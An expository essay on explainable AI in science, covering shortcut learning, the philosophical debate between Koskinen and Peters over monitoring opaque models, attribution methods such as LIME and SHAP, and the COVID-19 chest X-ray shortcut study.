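# Explainable AI in scientific research and the monitoring of opaque models

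## Opaque models in science and what it means to monitor them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a family of methods for finding out what a machine-learning model relies on when it produces an output. A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Engineers choose its general form, and an automatic procedure then adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs fit a collection of examples. Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, point to the use of such models in protein folding, climate modelling, astronomy, materials science and neuroscience. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that people cannot fully follow how an input leads to an output, even when they can see the code and every internal number.

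A scientist who accepts results from an opaque model risks relying on a model that is right for bad reasons, or wrong in a way that nobody can see from its output. Some philosophers and researchers hope that explanations reduce this risk by letting people notice when a model goes wrong. Judging that hope requires knowing how developers test models and what their tests miss.

### Training, testing and shortcuts

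A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as photographs of birds into species. Its developers start with examples that people have labelled, typically split them at random, and use the larger part for training. In a neural network, the kind of opaque model that comes up most often, simple units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The training procedure repeatedly runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and there are too many for anyone to follow the process. Buijsman and Durán put the number at millions in a typical model and trillions in the largest.

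The developers keep the smaller part of the collection out of training and test the network on it at the end. A network that had only memorised its training photographs would do badly on new ones, so high accuracy on the held-out examples is evidence that the network has found a regularity that extends past the training set, but not evidence of which regularity it has found. Both parts of the collection come from the same cameras, hospitals or archives, so a signal that predicts the label in one part predicts it about equally well in the other, even if it has no meaningful connection to the thing under study. Researchers call a predictive signal without that connection a shortcut, or a spurious signal.

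*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using posts from old internet discussion groups. It labelled 94% of the held-out messages correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. If the held-out messages have similar proportions, a rule that labels every message containing "Posting" as atheist will be right about 99% of the time on those messages. On messages from another source, where the word is equally common in both groups, the same rule does no better than chance. Removing the message headers did not fix the problem, because the classifier then relied on the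 names of people who posted often.

Data leakage is a closely related fault in which the training or evaluation data contain information that would not be available in real use, inflating measured performance. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patient ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome the model was supposed to predict. Accuracy on held-out data could not reveal the problem because the validation data had the same correlation.

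An external test, which evaluates a model on data from a different source than its training data, catches many shortcuts, but it requires suitable data with known right answers. Buijsman and Durán discuss a neural network that replaces part of the computation inside a climate model. It scored very well on its test set, but its developers reported that it could not handle temperatures above those in its training examples, in this case a sea-surface warming of more than 4 kelvin. The training examples came from a slower physical model, which could also be used to check the network under warmer conditions. Many scientific uses have no such source of ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of the model.

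### Opacity that study cannot cure

Publishing a model and studying it would not remove the opacity that troubles philosophers of science. Other kinds of opacity can be removed this way. A biologist who does not know how a sequencing machine works can take a course or ask the engineer who built it. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen, 2023) sets aside the case of a bank that keeps its loan-scoring algorithm from applicants as a trade secret, since the bank could publish the algorithm.

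Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, distinguished two kinds of epistemic opacity. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not, at that time, know every element of it that bears on knowledge. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person, being human, could not know all those elements. Learning can remove ordinary opacity but not essential opacity, which comes from the limits of human cognition. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, whose computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Koskinen extends the point to machine learning, where models are black boxes to their developers as well as their users. Reading one weight per second without sleep would take eleven and a half days for a million weights and about 32,000 years for a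 trillion, and the reader would still not know what the weights do together.

Because of the word "all" in the definition, a model may be essentially opaque to a person who knows a good deal about it, perhaps enough to catch its worst failings. An explanation can therefore be useful without eliminating opacity. The source of opacity is also disputed. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the limits of human agents at all. This disagreement changes little about how to check a model in practice, since on either view better training for scientists would not solve the problem.

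### Monitoring without watching every step

Scientists have long relied on instruments that they did not fully understand. Palermos and Pritchard (2015), in *The Distribution of Epistemic Agency*, start from the idea that a person's abilities to gain knowledge can extend to artifacts, so that a researcher and an instrument may form a single knowing system. Koskinen quotes their condition that the human in such a system must be "in a position to be responsive were there something wrong". Monitoring in this sense does not require constant attention. In a passage from 2014 that Clark (2016) quotes in *Erratum to: What 'Extended Me' knows*, Palermos describes thinkers who would notice and respond to a fault in the way they form beliefs, but who otherwise do not question each belief.

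Whether a model is being monitored depends on what would happen if something went wrong, so a record of success does not establish it. A technician can leave a laboratory freezer overnight because a rise in temperature would set off its alarm. If the alarm's battery is dead, the samples may still be cold in the morning, but nobody was monitoring them. Similarly, a long run of correct outputs from a model does not show that its users would have noticed a wrong one.

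Koskinen discusses an objection to this condition by the philosopher Andy Clark, who points out that people do not normally scrutinise their own memory as a process. On his view, an instrument that has truly become part of someone's mind should need no more supervision than memory does. Koskinen replies with an example from scientific practice, where historians check recollections before accepting them as evidence because they know how memory fails. Clark also grants that people should be cautious when they develop new technologies and learn to use them. His objection has some force for everyday knowledge, but it seems weak for research instruments, because other people will build on their results.

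Koskinen doubts that the users of an opaque classifier can meet the condition. Her illustration draws on an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small round patch that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. To the human eye, the patch is a jumble of colours. Koskinen writes that scientists will likely notice if a classifier labels a seagull as a toaster, but are in no position to recognise an equally bad error that is less conspicuous.

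In a hypothetical case, ecologists use a classifier to count two similar species of gull on a cliff, and it tends to choose the rarer species when the photograph is hazy. Every label names a bird that lives there and the yearly totals look reasonable, but a foggy summer will be recorded as the recovery of an endangered species. People would notice if the classifier labelled a gull as a toaster, because they already know that toasters do not nest on cliffs. They do not know the proportion of the two gulls, which is why they wanted the classifier. Inspecting the output does not reveal the error caused by haze, because the output looks plausible. Such subtle errors can arise in many areas of science, since researchers often use a model exactly where they have no other way to find the answer.

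Explanations are one of several defences. Buijsman and Durán describe a position on which belief in a model's output is justified if the model is reliable. The signs of reliability include verification and validation, robustness analyses, a history of successful use and expert knowledge. They add that the position leaves open how to combine these signs and for what range of cases a model counts as reliable. The ecologists could ask an expert to relabel a sample of photographs by hand and compare foggy days with clear ones, but they would first have to think of fog. Explanations could help monitoring by suggesting what to check. One that marked the grey background instead of the bird, for example, might lead the ecologists to consider fog.

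### What the main kinds of explanation show

The most widely used methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces the explanation after training, without changing the model. Several produce feature attributions, which give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a laboratory value) a score for its contribution to an output.

Gradient maps are the simplest of these. A gradient is a rate of change, in this case how much the score for "gull" would rise or fall if a pixel became slightly brighter. A computer can calculate this for every pixel, with the weights held fixed, and plot the sizes of the gradients over the photograph as a heat map. The map shows which tiny changes in this particular input the output is most sensitive to. Sensitivity can differ from importance, because a pixel that did much to raise the score may have a gradient near zero if the score has already levelled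 off.

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced it, divide a photograph into patches of similar pixels. LIME greys out random patches to make many altered copies and runs the model on each one. It then fits a weighted sum of a limited number of patches to the model's outputs, with copies that resemble the original counting more in the fit. This weighted sum is the surrogate model, and its coefficients are the explanation. They show how the presence or absence of each patch affects the output for images close to the original. A good fit for these images does not show how the model behaves on others. Ribeiro and colleagues also admit that this kind of explanation cannot capture some behaviour, such as a model labelling sepia-toned pictures as retro, because no single patch is responsible.

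Small choices change what a LIME score means. The surrogate is a weighted sum, which can produce any number, so it is an awkward match for a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 textbook, considers fitting the surrogate instead to the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This is a more natural match, but the coefficients then describe changes in a quantity further removed from the model's decision. LIME also generates the altered copies randomly. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the method fairly robust to this, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among the sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

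SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) takes from game theory a rule for dividing the proceeds of joint work among the people who did it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the workers and the output as the proceeds. Before any feature is known, the best guess is the model's average output. One then reveals the features one at a time and records how far each moves the expected output. When features interact, these amounts depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For a feature *i* in the full set of features *F*, the Shapley value is

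$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out *i*, *f(S)* is the expected output when only the features in *S* are known, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The values divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features. Lundberg and Lee proved that these are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties: the scores and the average output sum to this output; an absent feature gets zero; and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, no matter which other features are present, its score does not fall.

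The computation grows quickly because the number of groups doubles with each added feature, and thirty features already make more than a billion. Practical versions therefore use approximations. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the model-agnostic ones assume that features vary independently and that the model is linear. These assumptions rarely hold in science, because measurements are usually correlated and the models that need explaining are usually nonlinear.

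Scientists often need explanations in terms of concepts rather than pixels or single measurements. A concept test checks whether a network's output is sensitive to a concept that a person names, such as haze. The researcher collects photographs with and without haze, runs both sets through the network, and records the activity of the units in one of the middle layers. A simple classifier finds the direction in that activity which separates the two sets. The researcher can then check, over many photographs of the rarer gull, how often a small step in the direction of haze raises the score for that species. The method is good for following up a suspicion but poor for forming a new one, because it tests only the concepts that someone has thought to try.

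Some methods rank training examples by their influence on a given output, estimating how the output would have differed if each example had been missing. Retraining the network without each example in turn would measure this directly but takes far too much computation, so common methods use gradients to approximate the effect. An ecologist checking a doubtful gull identification might find a dozen mislabelled photographs at the top of the ranking. This would tell her which training examples influenced the identification, but not which part of the picture did.

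A procedure separate from the model produces all these explanations, so they can be wrong about the model. Koskinen points out that when a simpler model imitates an opaque one, nothing guarantees that it represents how the opaque model reached its conclusion. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it describes what the model computes.

### One function, two sets of scores

Methods can disagree even when both describe the model correctly, and a function small enough to follow in full shows how. Let *a* and *b* record whether a patient carries each of two genetic variants, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and let a model compute the risk score

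$$f(a,b) = 3a + 2b + ab$$

The last term adds one point when the patient has both variants. For such a patient, *a* = *b* = 1, and the score is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. An attribution method needs a baseline, the reference input that it measures a feature's contribution against. Here the baseline is a patient with neither variant, whose score is 0. A different baseline could give different attributions.

A variant's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two possible orders of adding the variants. If *a* comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 3, and *b* then raises it to 6, so each contributes 3. If *b* comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 2, and *a* then raises it to 6, so *b* contributes 2 and *a* contributes 4. The averages are 3.5 for *a* and 2.5 for *b*, which sum to 6 and split the extra point equally.

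Gradient times input, a common variation on the gradient map, multiplies each feature's rate of change by the feature's value. For this patient, the rate of change for *a* is 3 + *b* = 4, and for *b* it is 2 + *a* = 3. Both inputs equal 1, so the scores are also 4 and 3. They sum to 7, one more than the output, because both variants' scores include the full extra point.

Both pairs of numbers are correct. Gradient times input here gives the effect on the score of removing one variant while the other stays. Removing *a* from this patient lowers the score from 6 to 2, a fall of 4, and removing *b* lowers it from 6 to 3, a fall of 3. Gradient times input matches these falls exactly only because *f* is a straight line in each variable when the other is held fixed. In general, a gradient describes only small changes. The Shapley values divide the whole rise from 0 to 6 between the two variants.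 A researcher who wants to know how much the score would fall without one variant needs 4 and 3, and one who wants to apportion the score of 6 needs 3.5 and 2.5.

LIME can produce coefficients close to either pair. If the four possible combinations of variants count equally, the best-fitting weighted sum has coefficients of 3.5 and 2.5 and a constant of −0.25, so the surrogate gives this patient 5.75 instead of 6. As the weight of the most distant combination, the patient with neither variant, shrinks towards zero, the coefficients move towards 4 and 3. The user who sets the width of the neighbourhood is therefore choosing which question to answer, perhaps without knowing it. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's usual heuristic weighting does not recover the Shapley values, and they derived a weighting that does.

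Two methods can therefore disagree without either having failed, and their agreement does not show that the model is sound. Every figure above would be the same if *a* recorded which laboratory had processed the sample rather than a variant. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, raises a similar concern that when a model serves as a measuring instrument, explaining why it produced an output may do little to clarify whether the measurement is valid.

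### What to ask of an explanation

Whenever scientists use explanations to monitor an opaque model, they need to ask whether the explanation accurately describes the model and whether it reveals errors that nobody suspected. An unfaithful saliency map could highlight the gull in an image when the classifier relies on the fog, falsely reassuring its users. Whether an explanation reveals an unsuspected error depends on the reader as much as on the method. If a text classifier uses the word "Posting" to identify messages about atheism, anyone can see that the word is irrelevant. But a geneticist who finds an unfamiliar gene at the top of a ranking may be looking at a shortcut or a discovery.

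Palermos and Pritchard's condition requires someone to respond to the fault as well as see it. That person has to treat the odd feature as a warning and then withhold the result, run a further test or repair the data. With the patient identification numbers, responding would mean deleting the column and retraining the model.

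## The dispute between Koskinen and Peters over what explanations provide

Koskinen doubts that anyone can monitor an opaque classifier, and her doubt is part of a wider argument about trust between scientists. She holds that science depends on people who can answer for their work, and that nobody can fully answer for an essentially opaque model. Peters (2024) replied in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* that this standard would also disqualify human scientists, because nobody can see fully into their minds. He thinks explanations of an opaque model can provide the same kind of reasons that scientists give each other. If he is right, explanations are more useful for monitoring than Koskinen allows.

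### Trust, reliance and instruments

Most research is too large for one person to check. An ecologist who reports the decline of a seabird may depend on a statistician's calculations, another team's satellite data and field counts by people she has never met. Even with enough time, she would often lack the training to check their work. Koskinen reports that philosophers who study collective knowledge largely accept that such research requires trust as well as reliance, which she calls the "necessary trust view". The distinction between trust and reliance goes back to Annette Baier, who held that a person can betray someone's trust, whereas a thing can only disappoint someone who relies on it. A colleague who invents temperature readings betrays a technician's trust in a way that a broken freezer cannot.

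Scientists also trust each other to make acceptable choices about risk. Ecologists who count every doubtful photograph as the rarer gull may miss a decline in that species, and those who count it as the common gull may raise a false alarm. No measurement settles which mistake is worse. Anyone who uses the totals trusts that the ecologists chose sensibly and could explain how. To justify this trust, scientists document their procedures, review each other's papers and train students to avoid known errors.

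In this picture, a biologist may use an instrument that she does not understand, such as a sequencing machine, only if someone else understands it, takes responsibility for it and deserves trust. Koskinen compares this to crossing a bridge, where people trust the engineers and builders. With an essentially opaque model, no one can fill that role, since even its developers cannot fully say what balance it strikes between the two kinds of mistake. The scientist then depends on the model in a way that she previously depended only on people, and her reliance is blind because nobody else has the knowledge she lacks.

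Koskinen argues that philosophers have no account of trust that covers the use of opaque models, but she does not claim that the results are false. She accepts that, in practice, scientists justify their reliance on these models by testing and a record of success. She also sees no problem when a model only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then test by other means.

The step about instruments seems the most open to challenge. It moves from requiring that someone understand the instrument to requiring that someone fully grasp it. A bridge engineer can say what load a bridge will bear and what would make it fail without knowing every flaw in the steel. By this weaker standard, the developers of an opaque model would need to know the conditions under which it goes wrong, which is less than knowing everything it does but still a great deal.

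### Three accounts that do not close the gap

Koskinen looks for a solution in three philosophical accounts of how people and instruments produce knowledge together. Ronald Giere described the Hubble space telescope as part of a system of machines and people that achieves what none of its parts could achieve alone. In his view, only the people in the system are agents, because only they can take praise or blame. This account works for a telescope because somebody always has the job of knowing whether a piece of equipment is functioning correctly. Nobody can fully do that job for an essentially opaque classifier. Koskinen says the classifier becomes a "quasi-agent" that scientists depend on as they would on a colleague, although it cannot be held responsible for anything.

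Palermos and Pritchard accept that a person and an instrument can form a single agent, but only if the person meets the monitoring condition, which Koskinen doubts users of opaque models can do. Clark drops this condition, so his account comes closest to fitting such models.

She gives several reasons why it still falls short. A scientist who has used a microscope for years may stop thinking about how it works, but can still explain it or ask someone who can. Nobody can explain how an opaque model works. Clark and David Chalmers also held that a tool counts as part of people's minds only if they more or less automatically accept what it supplies, and computer scientists who keep attacking their own classifiers plainly do not. This second reason shows only that Clark's account describes the situation badly, and the scientists' suspicion is to their credit.

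Her most important reason concerns justification. In science, the justification of a claim does not depend on the thinking that led to it. A chemist may think of a molecular structure in a dream, but her colleagues will judge it by the measurements she publishes. The justification has to be public so that others can examine it. Koskinen writes that when a claim comes out of an opaque model, there may be no such independent justification, and scientists may get only a more or less accurate analysis of some features of the process that produced it.

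### Models that need no separate explanation

Peters first answers that scientists can often avoid the problem, because many of their models are simple enough to follow. His examples include linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements, and decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 for using interpretable models like these from the start in high-stakes applications. Such a model is its own explanation, so the question of faithfulness doesn't arise. If a short list of rules includes a patient's identification number, anyone who reads the rules can see the leak.

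Koskinen warned that reducing opacity could reduce usefulness. Rudin, whom Peters quotes, calls it a myth that more interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. In the quoted passage, she says that simple classifiers often perform about as well as deep neural networks once people have prepared the data, if the data are structured and the features are naturally meaningful. Peters also cites comparisons from 2021 and 2022 as evidence that simpler models often match or beat complex ones.

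Rudin's proviso matters because age, blood pressure and a laboratory value each mean something alone, while the brightness of one pixel does not. Before a short list of rules could identify gulls, someone would have to turn the pixels into features such as wing colour, and if a neural network did this, the process would be opaque again. The evidence therefore supports trying a simple model first, especially on tables of measurements, but gives less support for doing so with photographs or raw sequences.

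Readers can also miss errors in a readable model. For example, the risk score for two genetic variants would be wrong if one of its inputs actually recorded which laboratory produced the data, and readers might not notice. Peters accepts that some useful opaque models may have no equally accurate transparent replacement.

### Two meanings of taking responsibility

For those models, Peters argues that taking responsibility might involve either fully understanding everything relevant in the system's internal workings or being able to design, monitor and control the system so that its processing is reliable and follows accepted procedures. He reads Koskinen as requiring full understanding and argues that this is too demanding.

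One of Peters's examples is a three-year-old boy whose parents do not fully understand why he acts as he does. Law and common morality still usually hold them responsible for the damage he causes. His other example replaces the instrument with a researcher. Koskinen agrees that researchers cannot see all of their own thinking. If responsibility required full understanding, nobody could take responsibility for a researcher's conclusions, including the researcher, which Peters finds absurd.

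The example of the boy is the weaker one. Parents who pay for a window their son broke do not thereby vouch for his account of how it happened. Koskinen relies on a similar distinction in her rejoinder, *We Still Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (2024), which Peters quotes at several points in *Living with Uncertainty* (2024). She writes that scientists need to take informed epistemic responsibility, and that moral or legal responsibility does not generally require this. Developers can be morally responsible for building a tool even though they cannot take informed epistemic responsibility for it.

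Peters answers that developers have epistemic responsibility too, because they choose the training data, the training procedure and the tests, and these choices affect how reliable the system is. Both may be right, since Peters is discussing who is at fault when a tool is unreliable, while Koskinen is discussing who can vouch for a particular result.

The ability to design, monitor and control a system is a more reasonable standard than full understanding, and it is close to what people expect of bridge engineers. But developers who cannot tell that their gull classifier fails in haze do not meet the monitoring requirement, however carefully they supervised the training. Koskinen's worry about inconspicuous errors therefore still applies under this standard.

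Peters's own example of control has the same gap. In it, the developers of an image classifier use SHAP to find features that have little or no influence, consider removing or changing them, retrain the model and apply SHAP again. A shortcut usually has a strong influence, so this procedure would not remove it unless somebody recognised it as one.

Responsibility may also fall on the person who acts on an output. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that closing gaps in moral responsibility often requires a human who is directly responsible for particular decisions that an AI system supports. They think explanations that give reasons are often the most suitable way to make this possible. In a research group, that person would be the ecologist who puts the classifier's totals into a paper. Koskinen and Peters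 disagree mainly about whether existing explanations give her the right kind of reasons.

### Opaque minds and opaque models

Peters compares post hoc explanations of models with the reasons researchers give for their own conclusions. A researcher's stated reasons may not be the considerations that actually led her to a conclusion. She is under pressure to say something plausible that fits the data, and she may rationalise without knowing it. Scientists accept her account anyway if it is plausible, consistent and in line with the evidence. Peters thinks they should accept post hoc explanations of a model on similar terms, provided that the explanations are faithful enough and that experts have verified and validated the model. He notes one difference between the cases, which is that researchers can change their future thinking to match the reasons they gave, whereas a model needs its developers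 to make such changes.

In her rejoinder, Koskinen denies any parity. A researcher who classifies data can be trusted only if someone can describe the basis of the classification on request and explain the criteria in individual cases. In her view, an explanation of a classifier does not give researchers "even the theoretical possibility" of checking whether its decisions are morally and socially acceptable. Scientists, by contrast, can make public everything their colleagues need to evaluate a conclusion.

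Peters questions what Koskinen means by "everything". If it includes an accurate account of the mental processes behind a conclusion, scientists cannot provide it. If it does not, he sees no reason why the opacity of a model should matter. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques, protein deposits associated with the disease, and adds that she trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier classifications were highly accurate. These seem to be good reasons, and he argues that a model could come with counterparts to all of them: a map of the features that mattered most, details of its training and a measure of its accuracy.

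A distinction from the philosophy of action helps to test this comparison. A motivating reason is the consideration that led someone to act, and a normative reason is one that counts in favour of the act. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *AI & Society* (2026) that a good explanation requires motivating reasons but cannot provide them, while a justification needs only normative reasons. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

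The plaques are a normative reason for the diagnosis. Another radiologist can find them on the scan, and they would support the diagnosis even if the first radiologist had actually based it on the patient's age. Koskinen is therefore right that a human justification can be independent of the thinking that produced it.

A heat map over the same plaques is a claim about which part of the scan the model used. It supports the diagnosis only if someone adds that the marked area contains plaques and that plaques indicate the disease. A radiologist who can add this is justifying the diagnosis from the scan herself, and the map has only shown her where to look. If the model instead detects the disease early, from a faint texture that no radiologist can interpret, the map still marks an area, but nobody can say why that area matters. The case for the diagnosis then rests on the model's training and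 accuracy alone. The parity that Peters describes is therefore weaker when experts cannot check the answer themselves, which is when they most need the model.

Peters has a better case against Koskinen's demand for explicit criteria. An experienced birdwatcher may recognise a distant gull by the way it flies without being able to say exactly what she saw. Ecologists use such identifications, and they can check them by asking a second observer to identify the same birds independently and recording how often the two agree. As Peters says, external checks are much of what makes human judgement trustworthy. These checks do not transfer perfectly to models. Koskinen points out that scientific communities have established methods for catching typical human errors, but there is less experience with the errors of classifiers. Two networks trained on the same photographs may also have learned the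 same shortcut, in which case they will agree on the same mistakes.

Other philosophers put less weight on explanations. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good evidence from past cases. *Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2, a network that predicts protein structures, as a counterexample to Koskinen from scientific practice. But it is hard to know which past cases are enough, since the classifier that relied on the word "Posting" also had a good record.

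An explanation can justify rejecting a result even when it cannot justify accepting one. Peters gives the example of a heat map that correctly marks irrelevant features in an image, which suggests that the classification process is probably not valid. He also notes that LIME and SHAP let developers check whether sensitive features such as gender or race unduly affected a classification. A low score for gender would not rule this out, because the model might use height as a proxy for gender, but a high score would be a clear warning. Explanations can therefore provide the reasons for doubt that monitoring requires, so Koskinen's claim that they offer not even a theoretical possibility of checking is too strong.

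### Six checks on an explanation

A warning is worth acting on only if the explanation describes the model correctly, and Peters lists six ways for developers to test this. Suppose that LIME marks the grey background in photographs from the gull cliff. To check consistency, the developers could train several models on the same photographs and see whether LIME marks the background for all of them. They could also compare LIME's results with those of other methods, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to make a heat map from one of the network's later layers. Agreement in either test is weak evidence that the explanation is correct, but disagreement is hard to interpret because two models may really work differently, and two methods may measure different things about the same model.

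A perturbation test covers the marked area and measures whether performance falls. A fall suggests that the area mattered, but a photograph with a blank patch is unlike anything in the training data, which may be enough to lower performance. A causal test changes only a chosen feature. For example, the developers could add artificial haze to clear photographs and count how often the label switches to the rarer gull. This is the most direct of the six because only the haze can cause a switch, but the developers must already suspect haze to run the test.

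The last two checks test stability. In a robustness analysis, the developers use different subsets of the data or add noise to see whether the predictions and the marked features stay the same. In a sensitivity analysis, they slightly change the marked features and measure how much the output changes. Like a gradient map, this check can miss an important feature.

Peters concedes that no single method is foolproof but thinks that several together can provide strong validation. However, they validate only the explanation's faithfulness. The map of the grey background could rightly pass all six checks, because the classifier does use the background. Someone would still have to notice that the background has nothing to do with the species of gull. This is easy to notice with gulls, but it may be impossible to tell whether an unfamiliar gene is relevant.

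He also asks that explanations be understandable, plausible, consistent, and sufficiently faithful and complete. Requiring plausibility is risky for monitoring. Ecologists would find a map that marks the beak more plausible than one that marks the fog, and if they discarded the fog map, they would lose the evidence of the fault. On his account, scientists and developers would decide together how much faithfulness is sufficient, and their answer could vary with the stakes of a study. He accepts that current methods may need much improvement.

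### When simplification helps

The case for accepting explanations that are not completely faithful draws on science's use of idealisations, which are deliberate distortions such as frictionless planes in physics or perfectly rational agents in economics. Peters follows the philosopher Emily Sullivan in holding that such distortions can help scientists separate what is relevant from what is not, so strict fidelity is not always desirable. Sullivan also distinguishes successful idealisations from deceptive explanations. Will Fleisher argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations are best seen as idealised models, which can give real understanding of a system while misrepresenting parts of it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) similarly argues that these explanations can provide scientific insight, provided researchers treat them as approximations and test them rigorously against evidence.

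Whether a simplification is harmless depends on what someone wants to know, as the risk score for two genetic variants shows. LIME's best-fitting weighted sum, with all four combinations of variants counted equally, was 3.5*a* + 2.5*b* − 0.25. It differs from the true score by a quarter of a point for every patient because it has no term for the interaction between the variants. It still correctly shows which variant matters more, but someone who used it to find out whether the variants interact would wrongly conclude that they don't.

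A physicist who leaves out friction knows what she left out and can put it back to see how much the result changes, but a scientist with only a simplified account of an opaque model usually does not know what is missing. An account of the gull classifier that described its behaviour only on clear days could give the ecologists real understanding of how it identifies most birds. It would not help them notice that a foggy summer had inflated their count of the rarer species.

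## COVID-19 chest X-ray classifiers: explanations that exposed a shortcut

In 2020, many research groups trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. The usual laboratory test was slow and in short supply, so a quick answer from an X-ray would have been valuable. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that most of the networks' performance came from features unrelated to the disease. The study is a useful test of whether explanations help with monitoring, because the networks did well on held-out images.

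### How the source of an image predicted the label

Early in the pandemic, few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were publicly available, so developers combined them with negative images from older and much larger collections. *COVID-Net* (Wang, Lin and Wong, 2020) merged five repositories into a set of 13,975 images, of which only 358 showed COVID-19. All the images of people without pneumonia came from a repository that supplied no COVID-19 cases.

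DeGrave and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, Dataset I. The positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a repository of 408 X-rays from 262 patients, collected from scientific publications and websites. The negative images came from a repository of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients at a single hospital in the United States. Any consistent difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, therefore predicted the label perfectly. The researchers called this near worst-case confounding. A network that had learned only to recognise the source would classify every held-out image correctly.

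Dataset II was meant to be better. Its positive images (1,596 X-rays from 1,015 patients) and negative images (96,270 from 63,939 patients) came from the same region of Spain, and the same research team published both sets. But the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two sets covered different periods.

### The drop at new hospitals

The networks trained on Dataset I performed very well on held-out images from that dataset but lost half of their predictive performance on Dataset II. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on their own held-out images and poorly on the other dataset, which surprised the researchers. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If "half" refers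 to the margin over guessing, a nearly perfect network would fall to an AUC of about 0.75.

DeGrave and colleagues checked several causes of the drop other than shortcuts. Simpler models showed the same drop, so the size of the network did not explain it. The labels might also have meant different things across datasets. X-rays in publications probably show visible disease, while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some of those patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop persisted when the researchers counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These checks left shortcuts as the best explanation but did not show which ones the models used.

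### Attribution maps and generated images

To find the shortcuts, the researchers made attribution maps with a method called Expected Gradients. It compares an X-ray with many baseline images instead of one. A computer gradually blends each baseline into the X-ray and records how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way. For pixel *i* of image *x*, the score is

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

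Here *x′* is a baseline drawn at random from a collection *D*, *α* is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the blending has gone, *f* is the network's output, and 𝔼 is the average over many draws. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the baselines and the output responds to it during the blending. The blending reveals pixels that a simple gradient map can miss. In the earlier example of a risk score for two genetic variants, if the only baseline is the patient with neither variant, the rate of change for *a* during the blending is 3 + *α*, which averages 3.5, the same as the Shapley value.

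DeGrave and colleagues used negative training images as the baselines. Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, where signs of the disease would be. Many highlighted laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, or arrows and notes that appeared only in the GitHub images. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. In the map for one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners.

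An attribution map shows where in an image a network is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. To investigate that, the researchers used a CycleGAN, a system of neural networks that learns to convert images of one kind into another. One network turned negative X-rays into images resembling positive ones, and another did the reverse. Two more networks learned to tell the converted images from real ones, and their feedback trained the converters to make convincing changes. Training also required an image that was converted and then converted back to closely match the original, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

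The converted images had cloudier or clearer lungs, as a radiologist would expect. They also often gained or lost laterality markers and notes, and the brightness of their borders changed. The CycleGAN learned these differences from the two collections and not from the classifiers, so its images alone showed only which shortcuts were available. The researchers then gave the converted images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the opposite class. The classifiers must have relied on something that the CycleGAN had changed, but because it had changed lungs, markers and borders together, this test could not show which of them mattered.

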